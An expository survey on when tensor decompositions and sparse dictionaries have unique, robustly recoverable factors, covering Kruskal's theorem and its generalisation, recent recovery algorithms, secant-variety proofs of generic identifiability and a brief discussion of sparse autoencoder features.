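# Generic Identifiability and Robust Smoothed Recovery of Tensor and Dictionary Factors

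## What does it mean for factors to be unique or recoverable?

Tensor decomposition and dictionary learning both split data into simple parts. A tensor is an array of numbers with one or more indices, and a tensor decomposition expresses it as a sum of products of vectors. Dictionary learning expresses each data vector as a combination of a few vectors from a shared set. The vectors that make up the data are the factors, which in dictionary learning are also called atoms.

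Many uses of these methods depend on the answer being unique. For example, chemists decompose a tensor of fluorescence measurements to recover the spectra of the separate compounds in a mixture. *An Algorithm for Generic and Low-Rank Specific Identifiability of Complex Tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) traces this use to work from 1981. If a second set of spectra fitted the same measurements equally well, the chemists would have no reason to believe the first. Geometers, statisticians and computer scientists have proved many theorems that rule out a second answer. These theorems differ in which factors they cover, whether they allow errors in the data, and whether they come with a usable algorithm.

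### Tensors and rank

The order of a tensor is the number of its indices, so a vector has order one, a matrix order two, and an array with entries $T_{ijk}$ order three. The outer product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ of three vectors is the array with entries $a_i b_j c_k$, and any non-zero tensor of this form has rank one. The rank of a general tensor $T$ is the smallest $r$ for which

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i \otimes b_i \otimes c_i .$$

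A sum with this smallest number of terms is a tensor rank decomposition. We collect the vectors $a_i$ as the columns of a matrix $A$, and define $B$ and $C$ likewise.

For matrices this definition gives the ordinary rank, but *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) lists several ways in which higher-order tensors differ from matrices. An $n \times n \times n$ tensor can have rank on the order of $n^2$, far above $n$. A tensor's best rank-one approximation need not be one of the terms in its best rank-two approximation. Computing the rank is NP-hard for tensors of order three or higher, so no polynomial-time algorithm handles every case unless P = NP. A decomposition is called overcomplete when it has more terms than dimensions ($r > n$).

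The terms of a decomposition can be added in any order, and scale can move between the vectors of one term, since $a \otimes b \otimes c = (2a) \otimes (b/2) \otimes c$. "Unique" therefore always means unique up to order and scale.

### The rotation problem

Matrices have a much larger freedom. Let $M = AB^T = \sum_i a_i b_i^T$ with $r$ terms. Then for every invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$AB^T = (AR)(BR^{-T})^T ,$$

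because $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel in the middle. The columns of $AR$ and $BR^{-T}$ are new factors, and nothing in $M$ favours the old ones. Statisticians call this the rotation problem. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013), in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, trace it to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904. Matrix factors escape it only when $M$ has rank one or when the analyst adds a requirement such as orthogonality, as the singular value decomposition does.

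The $2 \times 2$ identity matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in many ways. It equals $e_1e_1^T + e_2e_2^T$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the coordinate vectors, and it also equals $uu^T + vv^T$ for $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, or for any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors. Adding a third index removes this ambiguity. The tensors $e_1^{\otimes 3} + e_2^{\otimes 3}$ and $u^{\otimes 3} + v^{\otimes 3}$ differ because their $(1,2,2)$ entries are $0$ and $1/\sqrt2$. A third-order tensor is a stack of matrices $A D_k B^T$ with common $A$ and $B$ and different diagonal weights $D_k$. A change of factors that keeps the weights diagonal for one matrix in the stack will usually fail to do so for another.

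### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is an $n \times m$ matrix $A$ whose columns are the atoms. The model for each data vector is

$$y = Ax + \text{noise},$$

where the code $x$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries and $k$ is much smaller than $m$. Usually $m > n$, so the dictionary is overcomplete. The analyst sees only the data vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $Y$, and must find both $A$ and the matrix $X$ of codes. Without sparsity the rotation problem would return at once, since $AX = (AR)(R^{-1}X)$. Sparsity is what stands in its way: for most choices of $R$ the new codes $R^{-1}X$ have hardly any zeros.

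Whether the codes are unique is a separate question from whether the dictionary is unique. Suppose $A$ is known. If two different $k$-sparse codes $x$ and $x'$ gave the same $y$, then $A(x - x') = 0$, so some set of at most $2k$ columns of $A$ would be linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) therefore states that every $k$-sparse code is unique if the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, is above $2k$. (For an overcomplete dictionary, the spark is one more than the Kruskal rank, the largest number $q$ such that every $q$ columns are linearly independent.) If $A$ is also unknown, it can be identified, even from noiseless data, only under further assumptions about the codes. Two encoders can also share a dictionary and reach the same accuracy, yet activate different atoms on a set of inputs with positive probability, as Nelson,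 Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show by constructing an example in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

The question has become pressing because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn dictionaries for a neural network's activations, the vectors passed between its layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e)$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$. Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on codes that are not sparse. The columns of $W_d$ are the atoms. Researchers interpret many of them as concepts and change the network's behaviour by raising or lowering single atoms. Such an interpretation is a claim about the network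 only if the features are canonical, meaning that the network and its data determine them regardless of the analyst's method, settings or random seed. Leask and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which canonical units must be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. Good reconstruction does not establish any of these properties because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, it cannot be used to distinguish between different hidden explanations of the same data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if activations are exact sparse combinations of atoms, with sufficiently varied codes, no other dictionary of comparable size and sparsity fits them. Dictionaries that fit only approximately need a separate theorem with separate assumptions.

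### Five guarantees

The distinction between exact and approximate data matters throughout the subject. The definitions below are for third-order tensors with a fixed format and a fixed number of terms $r$. A "list" means the vectors $a_i, b_i, c_i$ of all $r$ terms. For dictionaries, $Y$ replaces $T$, and the dictionary and codes replace the list.

| Guarantee | Factors covered | Data | Algorithm |
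|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness of one decomposition | one given list | exact | none |
| Generic uniqueness | all lists outside a set of measure zero | exact | none |
| Robust recoverability | lists that meet a quantitative condition | error up to a stated bound | none |
| Smoothed recoverability | any list, after a small random perturbation, with high probability | error up to a stated bound | not by definition, though the main theorems supply one |
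| Recovery in polynomial time | a class that the theorem names | exact or noisy, as the theorem specifies | yes |

A decomposition of $T$ into $r$ rank-one tensors is unique if every collection of $r$ rank-one tensors with sum $T$ consists of the same terms, up to order. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) uses this definition, and Chiantini and colleagues call the property specific identifiability. Theorems on specific identifiability give conditions on the terms of the given decomposition. The best known is Kruskal's condition on linear independence.

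Uniqueness is generic if there is a polynomial $P$ in the entries of the factors, not identically zero, such that the decomposition is unique for every list of factors with $P \neq 0$. The zeros of such a polynomial have measure zero, so a list drawn from any continuous probability distribution avoids them with probability one. For example, two vectors $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$ in the plane are generically linearly independent, with $P = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$. Here $P$ is explicit, but a generic uniqueness theorem often establishes only that some $P$ exists, which leaves open whether a particular list is among the exceptions.

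A list of factors is robustly recoverable if for every target accuracy $\varepsilon' > 0$ there is a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, given by an explicit formula, such that every rival list with factors of bounded length and a tensor within $\varepsilon$ of $T$ has factors within $\varepsilon'$ of the original ones, after reordering and rescaling. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013) prove a theorem of this type in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, where $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon'$ divided by a polynomial in the dimensions, the number of terms, the lengths of the factors and a measure of how close the factors come to linear dependence. The bound on length is needed because two very large terms that almost cancel can approximate a sum of three moderate ones. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are linearly independent, the tensor $a \otimes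 a \otimes b + a \otimes b \otimes a + b \otimes a \otimes a$ has rank three, but the two-term expression $t(a + b/t)^{\otimes 3} - t\,a^{\otimes 3}$ approaches it as $t$ grows.

In the smoothed model, an adversary picks any list of bounded length, and independent Gaussian noise of size $\rho$ then shifts every factor. The goal is to recover the shifted list, not the adversary's original. Smoothed recoverability means that, for every list the adversary can pick, the shifted list is robustly recoverable with probability close to one, with a tolerance no worse than inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\rho$. The random shift helps recovery by removing bad coincidences among the factors, while error in the measured tensor, which may be adversarial, makes the factors harder to recover.

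Factors are recoverable in polynomial time if there is an algorithm that, for every input in a stated class, returns them to a stated accuracy within a polynomial time bound. A randomised algorithm may fail with small probability. The claim must specify the class because the problem over all tensors is NP-hard. Kothari and colleagues compare three common classes. Generic factors are all those outside a measure-zero set, and results for them tend to assume an exact tensor and exact arithmetic. Smoothed factors are chosen by an adversary and then perturbed, and results for them must also deal with numerical stability. Random factors are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian. Randomness is a strong assumption because random vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, and the best algorithms for this class exploit that. Smoothed factors can keep almost all of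 the adversary's structure, since the perturbation may be smaller than the original vectors by a large polynomial factor.

### Which guarantees imply which

If a decomposition of $T$ is robustly recoverable, then it is unique. Any decomposition that reproduces $T$ exactly does so within every tolerance $\varepsilon$, so its factors are within every $\varepsilon'$ of the original factors and therefore equal them.

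Conversely, a unique decomposition of $T$ always tolerates *some* error, as long as the alternatives have bounded length. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of these alternatives whose tensors approach $T$ while their terms stay a fixed distance from those of the unique decomposition. Some subsequence would converge to a second decomposition of $T$, which contradicts uniqueness. This argument doesn't determine how much error is tolerated, and the amount could be so small that no measurement is accurate enough. The main content of a robust theorem is therefore its explicit formula for $\varepsilon$.

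Generic uniqueness does not guarantee that a specific list of factors is unique, because that list may belong to the exceptional set. One unique decomposition is also not enough to prove generic uniqueness. Chiantini and colleagues have a computational test for generic uniqueness. To apply it to a specific decomposition, they must also check that the tensor is a nonsingular point of the set they study.

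Smoothed recoverability implies generic uniqueness if it holds for every $\rho > 0$ with a failure probability below a fixed constant less than one. Polynomial equations and inequalities define the set of lists whose decomposition is not unique, so this set either lies within the zeros of a single non-zero polynomial or contains a small ball. If it contained a ball, the adversary could choose the centre, and a sufficiently small perturbation would almost always stay inside, contradicting the bound on failure. Smoothed results also cover Gaussian random factors when the theorem allows the adversary to choose zero vectors, because the factors are then just the perturbation. A result for random factors does not imply a comparable smoothed result.

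A generic guarantee does not imply a smoothed or robust one. Take the columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,t)$. They are linearly independent for every $t \neq 0$, so a linear system with these columns generically has exactly one solution. But when $t = 10^{-6}$, solving the system can magnify an error in the data about 1.4 million times. The condition number is the largest magnification of an infinitesimal error. In the smoothed-analysis paper, Bhaskara and colleagues write that earlier algorithms for generic overcomplete tensors have no known tolerance to noise because they solve linear systems that generically have full rank but may have large condition numbers. Vijayaraghavan describes smoothed analysis as the quantitative counterpart of genericity.

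The literatures disagree about how much this matters in practice. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, hold that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis, since an analyst is unlikely to meet parameters from a set of measure zero. Their leading example is a family of mixture models for binary data that statisticians had used for decades, for instance to classify bacteria, although some of its parameters were known to be non-identifiable. The argument is sound for the question they ask, because they define identifiability by a hypothetical exact knowledge of the distribution and treat it as a prerequisite of inference. But an analyst with finite data may also be unable to recover parameters accurately *near* the exceptional set, and that region has positive measure. An average over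 $N$ samples typically has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so with the magnification above, an answer accurate to 0.01 could take some $2 \times 10^{16}$ samples.

If an algorithm receives only $T$ and provably returns the true factors for every list in some class, then no two lists in that class can produce the same tensor, so proving the algorithm correct also proves uniqueness within the class. But uniqueness alone does not provide an algorithm. Decompositions of generic $n \times n \times n$ tensors are unique for ranks up to a constant times $n^2$, while the polynomial-time method of Kothari and colleagues only handles ranks up to just below $2n$. Speed and robustness to noise are also independent. Kothari and colleagues assume exact linear algebra and leave the stability of their method to future work. The algorithm that Bhaskara and colleagues give with their robust uniqueness theorem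 accepts a noisy tensor, but its running time is exponential in the square of the rank.

Agreement between repeated runs of a method is not equivalent to any of the five guarantees. Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can check whether runs agree on a real network without knowing the true factors, if there are any. If two runs disagree, at least one has missed the true factors. Agreement is less conclusive, because a consistently biased method would return the same wrong dictionary every time.

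## When does a given tensor have only one decomposition?

In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published a condition that guarantees that one particular decomposition is the only one. It uses the Kruskal rank of each factor matrix, the largest $k$ such that *every* $k$ columns are linearly independent. The ordinary rank requires only *some* independent set of that size, so the Kruskal rank is never larger, and two parallel columns are enough to bring it down to one. Let $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ be the Kruskal ranks of the factor matrices of a third-order tensor $T$ with $r$ terms. If

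$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2r + 2,$$

then $T$ has rank $r$ and its decomposition into $r$ terms is unique. Kruskal wanted the result for latent-class models in psychometrics, according to Rhodes (2010), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, and statisticians have since used it to prove many other models with hidden variables identifiable.

No Kruskal rank can exceed $r$, so the inequality implies that each of the three is at least two. This condition is necessary for uniqueness. Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, considers two terms with a common first vector. Their sum is $a \otimes (b_1 \otimes c_1 + b_2 \otimes c_2)$, and the bracket is a matrix of rank two, so its decomposition is not unique because of the rotation problem.

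Sidiropoulos and Bro proved in 2000 that the decomposition of a tensor of order $m$ is unique if the $m$ Kruskal ranks add up to at least $2r + m - 1$. When $m = 3$, this is Kruskal's inequality.

Suppose the factors of a $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor are in general position, meaning that any four columns of each factor matrix are independent. With five or six terms, each Kruskal rank is four, so the three ranks sum to $12$. The theorem requires a sum of at least $2 \cdot 5 + 2 = 12$ for five terms, so that decomposition is unique. For six terms it requires $14$, so it does not apply. Over the complex numbers, almost every $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor of rank six has exactly two decompositions. For $n \times n \times n$ tensors in general position, the theorem covers ranks up to $\tfrac32 n - 1$.

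### Why the condition is enough

Kruskal's proof compares the given decomposition with a rival one that has factor matrices $A'$, $B'$, $C'$ and the same number of terms. Choose a vector $x$ and add up the slices of $T$ along the third index with the entries of $x$ as weights. The result is a matrix that both decompositions must reproduce:

$$T_x = \sum_i (c_i \cdot x)\, a_i b_i^T = \sum_i (c'_i \cdot x)\, a'_i b_i'^T .$$

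A term drops out of the first sum when $x$ is orthogonal to $c_i$, and out of the second when $x$ is orthogonal to $c'_i$. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the numbers of terms that remain. The rank of $T_x$ is at most $w'$, and an inequality of Sylvester's for matrix products gives a lower bound from the original factors:

$$\operatorname{rank} T_x \ge \min(k_A, w) + \min(k_B, w) - w .$$

In the $4 \times 4 \times 4$ case with five terms, if $x$ is orthogonal to three columns of $C'$, at most two rival terms remain, so $T_x$ has rank at most two. If $w$ of the original terms remain, the lower bound on the rank is $3$, $4$ and $3$ for $w = 3$, $4$ and $5$. At most two original terms can therefore remain, so $x$ is also orthogonal to at least three columns of $C$. This reasoning fails with six terms because three rival terms could remain, which allows $T_x$ to have rank three. The lower bound is only $3$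 for $w = 5$ and $2$ for $w = 6$, so a matrix of rank three could involve five or all six of the original terms.

In general, Kruskal's inequality implies that every $x$ orthogonal to at least $k_C - 1$ columns of $C'$ is orthogonal to at least as many columns of $C$ as of $C'$. The permutation lemma, the main step of the proof, uses this to match the columns of $C'$ with those of $C$. The vectors orthogonal to $x$ form a hyperplane, so any hyperplane that contains at least $k_C - 1$ columns of $C'$ contains at least as many columns of $C$ as of $C'$. Induction extends this comparison to subspaces of lower and lower dimension, down to lines. The line through any column of $C'$ must therefore contain a column of $C$. No two columns of $C$ are parallel, so the columns match one to one, up to scale. The same argument applies to $A$ and $B$. A further independence argument shows that the three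 matchings agree, so each $a_i$ is still grouped with its own $b_i$ and $c_i$. Landsberg's version of the proof is two pages long, compared with sixteen for Kruskal's, mostly because it uses points and hyperplanes instead of coordinates.

Rhodes avoids the permutation lemma and uses induction on the number of terms. Let $g_A = r - k_A$ be the gap between the number of columns and the Kruskal rank, and define $g_B$ and $g_C$ likewise. Kruskal's inequality then becomes $g_A + g_B + g_C \le r - 2$. The proof deletes terms by projecting chosen columns of one factor matrix to zero. In the hardest case, the inequality is tight. A projection of the third index then deletes $g_A + g_B$ terms of the second decomposition. Projections of the first two indices delete equally many terms of the original, and the remaining columns of $A$ and of $B$ are then linearly independent. Each side has $g_C + 2$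 terms left. Tensors of this kind are easy to analyse because suitable products of their slices and inverse slices have common eigenspaces, which both decompositions must share. These eigenspaces yield a small group of columns with the same span in both decompositions. Projecting that group to zero leaves a smaller tensor that still satisfies Kruskal's condition, so the induction continues. The proof works over any field. It also shows that the gaps limit how many terms must be deleted before the rest can be diagonalised, and that at least two terms must remain.

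### Sharpness and a weaker condition

The inequality cannot be relaxed by one. For four terms in general position in a $3 \times 3 \times 3$ tensor, the Kruskal ranks add up to $9$, one short of the required $10$. A rank-one tensor of this size has $3 + 3 + 3 - 2 = 7$ free parameters, so four of them have $28$, while the tensor has only $27$ entries. Almost every such list of factors therefore belongs to a continuous family of lists that give the same tensor. Harm Derksen proved in 2013 that the higher-order inequality is sharp in the same sense.

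But the condition is not necessary. Kruskal rank depends on the worst set of columns, so a single coincidence among a few factors lowers it for the whole matrix. Lovitz (2020), in *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, conjectured that ordinary ranks could replace Kruskal ranks if one checks every subset of terms, and proved special cases. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, proved the conjecture in full. For a third-order tensor, their condition is

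$$\operatorname{rank} A_S + \operatorname{rank} B_S + \operatorname{rank} C_S \ge 2|S| + 2$$

for every set $S$ of two or more terms, where $A_S$ contains only the columns of $A$ that belong to $S$. For order $m$, the right-hand side is $2|S| + m - 1$.

The following example satisfies the weaker condition but not Kruskal's. Let $A$ have columns $e_1, e_2, e_1+e_2, e_3$, let $B$ have columns $e_3, e_1, e_2, e_1+e_2$, and let $C$ be the $4 \times 4$ identity matrix. The first three columns of $A$ are dependent, and so are the last three of $B$, so the Kruskal ranks are $2$, $2$ and $4$. Their sum is $8$, but Kruskal's theorem requires $10$. The weaker condition holds because the ranks sum to $3 + 3 + 4 = 10$ for all four terms, at least $8$ for each set of three, and $6$ for each pair. The decomposition is unique because the two dependencies involve different sets of terms.

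The proof uses what Lovitz and Petrov call a splitting theorem. A collection of vectors splits if it divides into two non-empty groups whose spans share only the zero vector. The theorem guarantees that a collection of rank-one tensors splits whenever its factors span enough dimensions relative to the number of tensors. To compare two decompositions of $T$, the proof combines the terms of the first with the negatives of the terms of the second, so the whole collection sums to zero. When it splits, the sums of the two groups are negatives of each other and lie in spans that share only zero, so each group also sums to zero. Repeated splitting ends with pairs, each containing a term from the first decomposition and an equal term from the second.

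The weaker condition is also easier to check. Computing the Kruskal rank of a matrix is NP-hard, so no efficient method can verify Kruskal's condition for every list of factors unless P = NP. Lovitz and Petrov thought that their condition would be about as hard to check, since it appears to require a separate test of each of the $2^r$ subsets. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, showed that it can be checked in polynomial time. Let $f(S)$ be the sum of the ranks minus $2|S|$. This function is submodular, which means that the change in $f$ from adding a given term to $S$ never grows as $S$ gains other terms. Standard algorithms can therefore minimise it in polynomial time. Minimising $f$ once for each pair of terms, over all the sets that contain the pair, determines whether $f(S)$ is always large enough.

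### Finding the decomposition

The proofs by Kruskal, by Rhodes, and by Lovitz and Petrov don't give a practical way to find the factors from $T$. In 2014 Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan offered $100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under Kruskal's condition. Domanov and De Lathauwer published an algorithm the same year, but it runs in polynomial time only if a certain parameter stays bounded.

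In 2026, Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan gave a simpler algorithm and fully analyzed its running time in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*. Let $k = 2r + 2 - \max(k_A + k_B,\, k_A + k_C,\, k_B + k_C)$, which is at most each of the three Kruskal ranks, and suppose that $C$ has the smallest Kruskal rank. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. **Random projection.** Multiply the third index of $T$ by a random matrix with $k$ rows. This replaces $C$ with a matrix $Q$ that has $k$ rows and columns $q_1, \dots, q_r$. With probability one, every $k$ columns of $Q$ are independent.
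2. **Slice combinations of minimum rank.** Combine the $k$ slices of the projected tensor with weights $(z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, 1)$ to form a matrix $M(z)$. Term $i$ drops out of $M(z)$ exactly when $(z,1) \cdot q_i = 0$, an equation that defines a hyperplane $H_i$ in the space of the $z$'s. At most $k-1$ terms can drop out at once. Kruskal's condition ensures that $M(z)$ has its smallest possible rank, $r - k + 1$, exactly when $k - 1$ terms drop out. The algorithm finds these $z$ by solving the polynomial equations that force the rank down.
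3. **Intersecting hyperplanes.** The solutions are the points where $k-1$ of the hyperplanes meet. Each true hyperplane contains more of these points than any other hyperplane does, so the algorithm draws sets of $k-1$ points, passes a hyperplane through each set and counts the points on it. The true hyperplanes give the columns of $Q$, up to scale.
4. **Remaining factors.** Once $Q$ is available, a projection deletes $k-2$ terms. The remaining columns of $A$ and of $B$ are linearly independent, so simultaneous diagonalisation, also called Jennrich's algorithm, recovers them. The deleted terms follow by subtraction, and $C$ by solving a linear system.

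When a $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor is a sum of five terms, $k = 4$ and the $H_i$ are five planes in three-dimensional space. Any three of these planes meet in a point, which makes ten points, and $M(z)$ has rank two at each point. Each of the five planes contains six of the ten points, and no other plane contains that many.

The algorithm tries each possible value of $k$ and each choice of the matrix with the smallest Kruskal rank, so neither has to be known in advance. It checks each candidate decomposition against $T$. Once deterministic steps replace the random ones, the output depends only on $T$, so any decomposition of $T$ that satisfies Kruskal's condition must equal that output. This gives a new proof of uniqueness.

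For an $n \times n \times n$ tensor, the running time is $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial if $k$ is bounded. For example, $k$ is bounded when the Kruskal ranks are $r$, $r-1$ and $3$, a case for which Bhargava and colleagues knew of no earlier sub-exponential bound. But if the three Kruskal ranks are equal and the inequality is tight, $k$ is about $2r/3$ and the running time is exponential.

The algorithm therefore left the prize question open, and its approach could not have settled it. In *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) studied the sets of slice combinations whose rank is below a given bound. The dimensions of these sets determine the Kruskal ranks, which are NP-hard to compute. Any algorithm that implicitly determines those dimensions, as this one does, therefore cannot run in polynomial time unless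 P = NP.

Sivan then answered the question with an algorithm that never searches for special slice combinations. It runs in time polynomial in the number of entries of $T$ and works under the Lovitz–Petrov condition, and so under Kruskal's as well. For a third-order tensor, choose a random vector $p = (p_A, p_B, p_C)$ with one part for each index. Let $T_{p_C}$ be the combination of slices along the third index with weights $p_C$, define $T_{p_A}$ and $T_{p_B}$ likewise, and arrange the three matrices in a larger one:

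$$\Omega_p = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & T_{p_C} & -T_{p_B} \\ -T_{p_C}^T & 0 & T_{p_A} \\ T_{p_B}^T & -T_{p_A}^T & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each term of $T$ contributes a matrix of rank two to $\Omega_p$. The Lovitz–Petrov condition makes these contributions independent, so the total rank is $2r$. We then choose a random vector $q$ that $\Omega_p$ sends to zero and form $\Omega_q$ in the same way. $\Omega_q$ is the sum of the same $r$ contributions, each multiplied by a different number. An eigenvalue computation on $\Omega_q \Omega_p^{-1}$, restricted to the space where the inverse exists, separates the contributions, and we can read the factors from their blocks.

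The $4 \times 4 \times 4$ case again shows why five terms are the limit. Here $\Omega_p$ is a $12 \times 12$ matrix that always sends $p$ to zero, so its rank is at most $11$. Five terms give it rank $10$, which leaves one direction in the kernel for $q$ besides that of $p$. Six independent contributions would need rank $12$, which exceeds the bound.

After finding a decomposition, the user can check the Lovitz–Petrov condition in polynomial time. If it holds, the decomposition is unique and has the fewest possible terms.

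### Exact tensors only

Both 2026 algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, and Sivan's also assumes exact polynomial roots. Bhargava and colleagues note that theirs can work with fractions if the true factors are rational, but the tensor must still be exact. In the $4 \times 4 \times 4$ example, the second step looks for matrices of rank two. A $4 \times 4$ matrix must meet four independent conditions to have rank two, but $z$ has only three coordinates to adjust. The ten solutions exist because of $T$'s special structure, and almost any small error in its entries removes all of them.

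Kruskal's theorem has the same limitation, because Kruskal rank registers only whether columns are dependent and not how close they come to it. Take the tensor

$$T = e_1^{\otimes 3} + (e_1 + t e_2)^{\otimes 3}.$$

For every $t \ne 0$, the three Kruskal ranks are two, so their sum is the required $6$ and the two-term decomposition is unique. But when $t = 0.01$, every entry of $T$ is within $0.00005$ of the corresponding entry of the single term $2(e_1 + \tfrac{t}{2} e_2)^{\otimes 3}$. An analyst whose measurements are less accurate than that cannot tell whether there are two components or one, although the theorem guarantees that $T$ determines both the number of components and their directions.

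Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that if $k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2r + 1$, one less than Kruskal requires, then tensors of rank below $r$ cannot come arbitrarily close to $T$. This rules out degenerations in which two huge terms nearly cancel and approximate a sum of three. But the result gives no minimum distance, and in the example above the distance shrinks in proportion to $t^2$. A bound on the error needs a quantitative hypothesis. For example, the robust version of Kruskal's theorem by Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan requires the smallest singular value of every set of $k$ columns to be above a stated threshold.

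## Why do almost all low-rank tensors have only one decomposition?

By Kruskal's theorem, a $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensor in general position has only one decomposition if its rank is at most 14. Algebraic geometers have proved the same for almost all tensors of this size with rank 15 to 35.

The parameter count that ruled out uniqueness for four terms in a $3 \times 3 \times 3$ tensor also sets the upper limit in general. A list of $r$ terms has $r(3n-2)$ free parameters, while an $n \times n \times n$ tensor has only $n^3$ entries. If

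$$r > \frac{n^3}{3n-2},$$

uniqueness fails for almost every list. For $n = 10$ the limit is $1000/28 \approx 35.7$. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, give the limit for an $a \times b \times c$ tensor as $abc/(a+b+c-2)$.

These theorems are about tensors built by adding $r$ general terms, not tensors with random entries. Strassen and Lickteig proved that a general $n \times n \times n$ tensor over the complex numbers has rank $n^3/(3n-2)$, rounded up, except when $n = 3$, where the rank is five. A random $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensor therefore has rank 36. Its 36 terms have 1,008 parameters, but the tensor has only 1,000 entries, so its decompositions form an eight-dimensional family.

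### Secant varieties and defectivity

All numbers are complex until real factors come up below. The tensors of rank at most $r$, together with their limits, form the $r$-th secant variety of the set of rank-one tensors. A variety is the solution set of a system of polynomial equations, and a secant is a line through two points of a curved set. Some of the limits have rank higher than $r$. For example, sums of two huge rank-one terms can approach a rank-three tensor. *Unrestrictions and concise secant varieties* (Jagiełła and Jelisiejew, 2026) describes these limits as very poorly understood already for $r \ge 4$. The higher-rank limits make up a negligible part of the variety, so they don't affect statements about almost all tensors in it.

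We expect the secant variety to have dimension $r(3n-2)$, or $n^3$ if that is smaller, and call it defective if its dimension is lower. *The Hitchhiker Guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (Bernardi, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) traces the subject to a nineteenth-century example that amounts to symmetric $3 \times 3$ matrices of the form $aa^T + bb^T$. The expected dimension here is six, because the two vectors have six parameters and a symmetric matrix of this size has six independent entries. But all these sums have determinant zero, and they form a set of dimension five. The missing dimension comes from the rotation problem, since rotating the pair $(a,b)$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

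Suppose that $r$ is within the parameter limit. Almost every tensor in the secant variety has infinitely many decompositions into $r$ terms if the variety is defective, and finitely many if it is not. Proving generic identifiability requires a further argument to show that this finite number is one.

### A proof from one random point

Terracini's lemma, from 1911, reduces the dimension of a secant variety to linear algebra. When the vectors of a term $a \otimes b \otimes c$ change slightly, the term changes by

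$$\dot a \otimes b \otimes c + a \otimes \dot b \otimes c + a \otimes b \otimes \dot c .$$

All such changes form the tangent space at that term, which has dimension $3n-2$. By the lemma, the tangent space to the secant variety at a general sum of $r$ terms is the span $H$ of the $r$ separate tangent spaces. The dimension of $H$ is the rank of a matrix with $r(3n-2)$ columns.

For $n = 10$ and $r = 35$, this matrix has 1,000 rows and 980 columns. If a computer picks one random list of factors and finds that the rank is 980, then some $980 \times 980$ block has a non-zero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in the entries of the factors, and a polynomial that is non-zero at one point is non-zero outside a set of measure zero. A single calculation therefore proves that almost all lists give rank 980. If the rank comes out lower, the test is inconclusive, because the chosen list may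 lie in the exceptional set of measure zero.

Rounding errors would invalidate such a proof, so Chiantini and colleagues (2014) use whole-number factors and compute modulo 127. A determinant that is non-zero modulo 127 cannot be zero, so full rank modulo 127 implies full rank over the complex numbers.

The same tangent spaces can rule out a second decomposition. Suppose that $p_1 + \dots + p_r$ and $q_1 + \dots + q_r$ are two decompositions of a general tensor. By Terracini's lemma, $H$ contains the tangent space at every $p_i$ and every $q_i$. The decomposition is therefore unique if the $p_i$ are the only rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces lie in $H$. A format is tangentially weakly defective if this condition fails for general terms. Chiantini and Ottaviani proved that it is enough to check the condition for one particular list of terms. Their program checked it by solving polynomial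 equations, and already needed too much time and memory for $n = 8$.

Chiantini and colleagues replaced these equations with another rank computation. If a second decomposition exists, varying the weights of the $q_i$ changes the sum but not $H$. The terms of the decomposition that started at the $p_i$ move with the sum, while their tangent spaces stay inside $H$. The points whose tangent spaces lie in $H$ therefore include a curve through $p_1$, so showing that $p_1$ is isolated among them rules out a second decomposition.

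In the example with 35 terms, $H$ has dimension 980, so 20 linear equations define it. On the rank-one tensors, each equation's value and first derivatives are zero at $p_1$. Its second derivatives at $p_1$ form a $27 \times 27$ matrix, because a rank-one tensor can vary in 27 directions if we ignore scale. The program places the 20 matrices side by side. If the combined matrix has rank 27, then after any small move away from $p_1$ other than rescaling, $H$ no longer contains the tangent space, and uniqueness follows for almost all lists.

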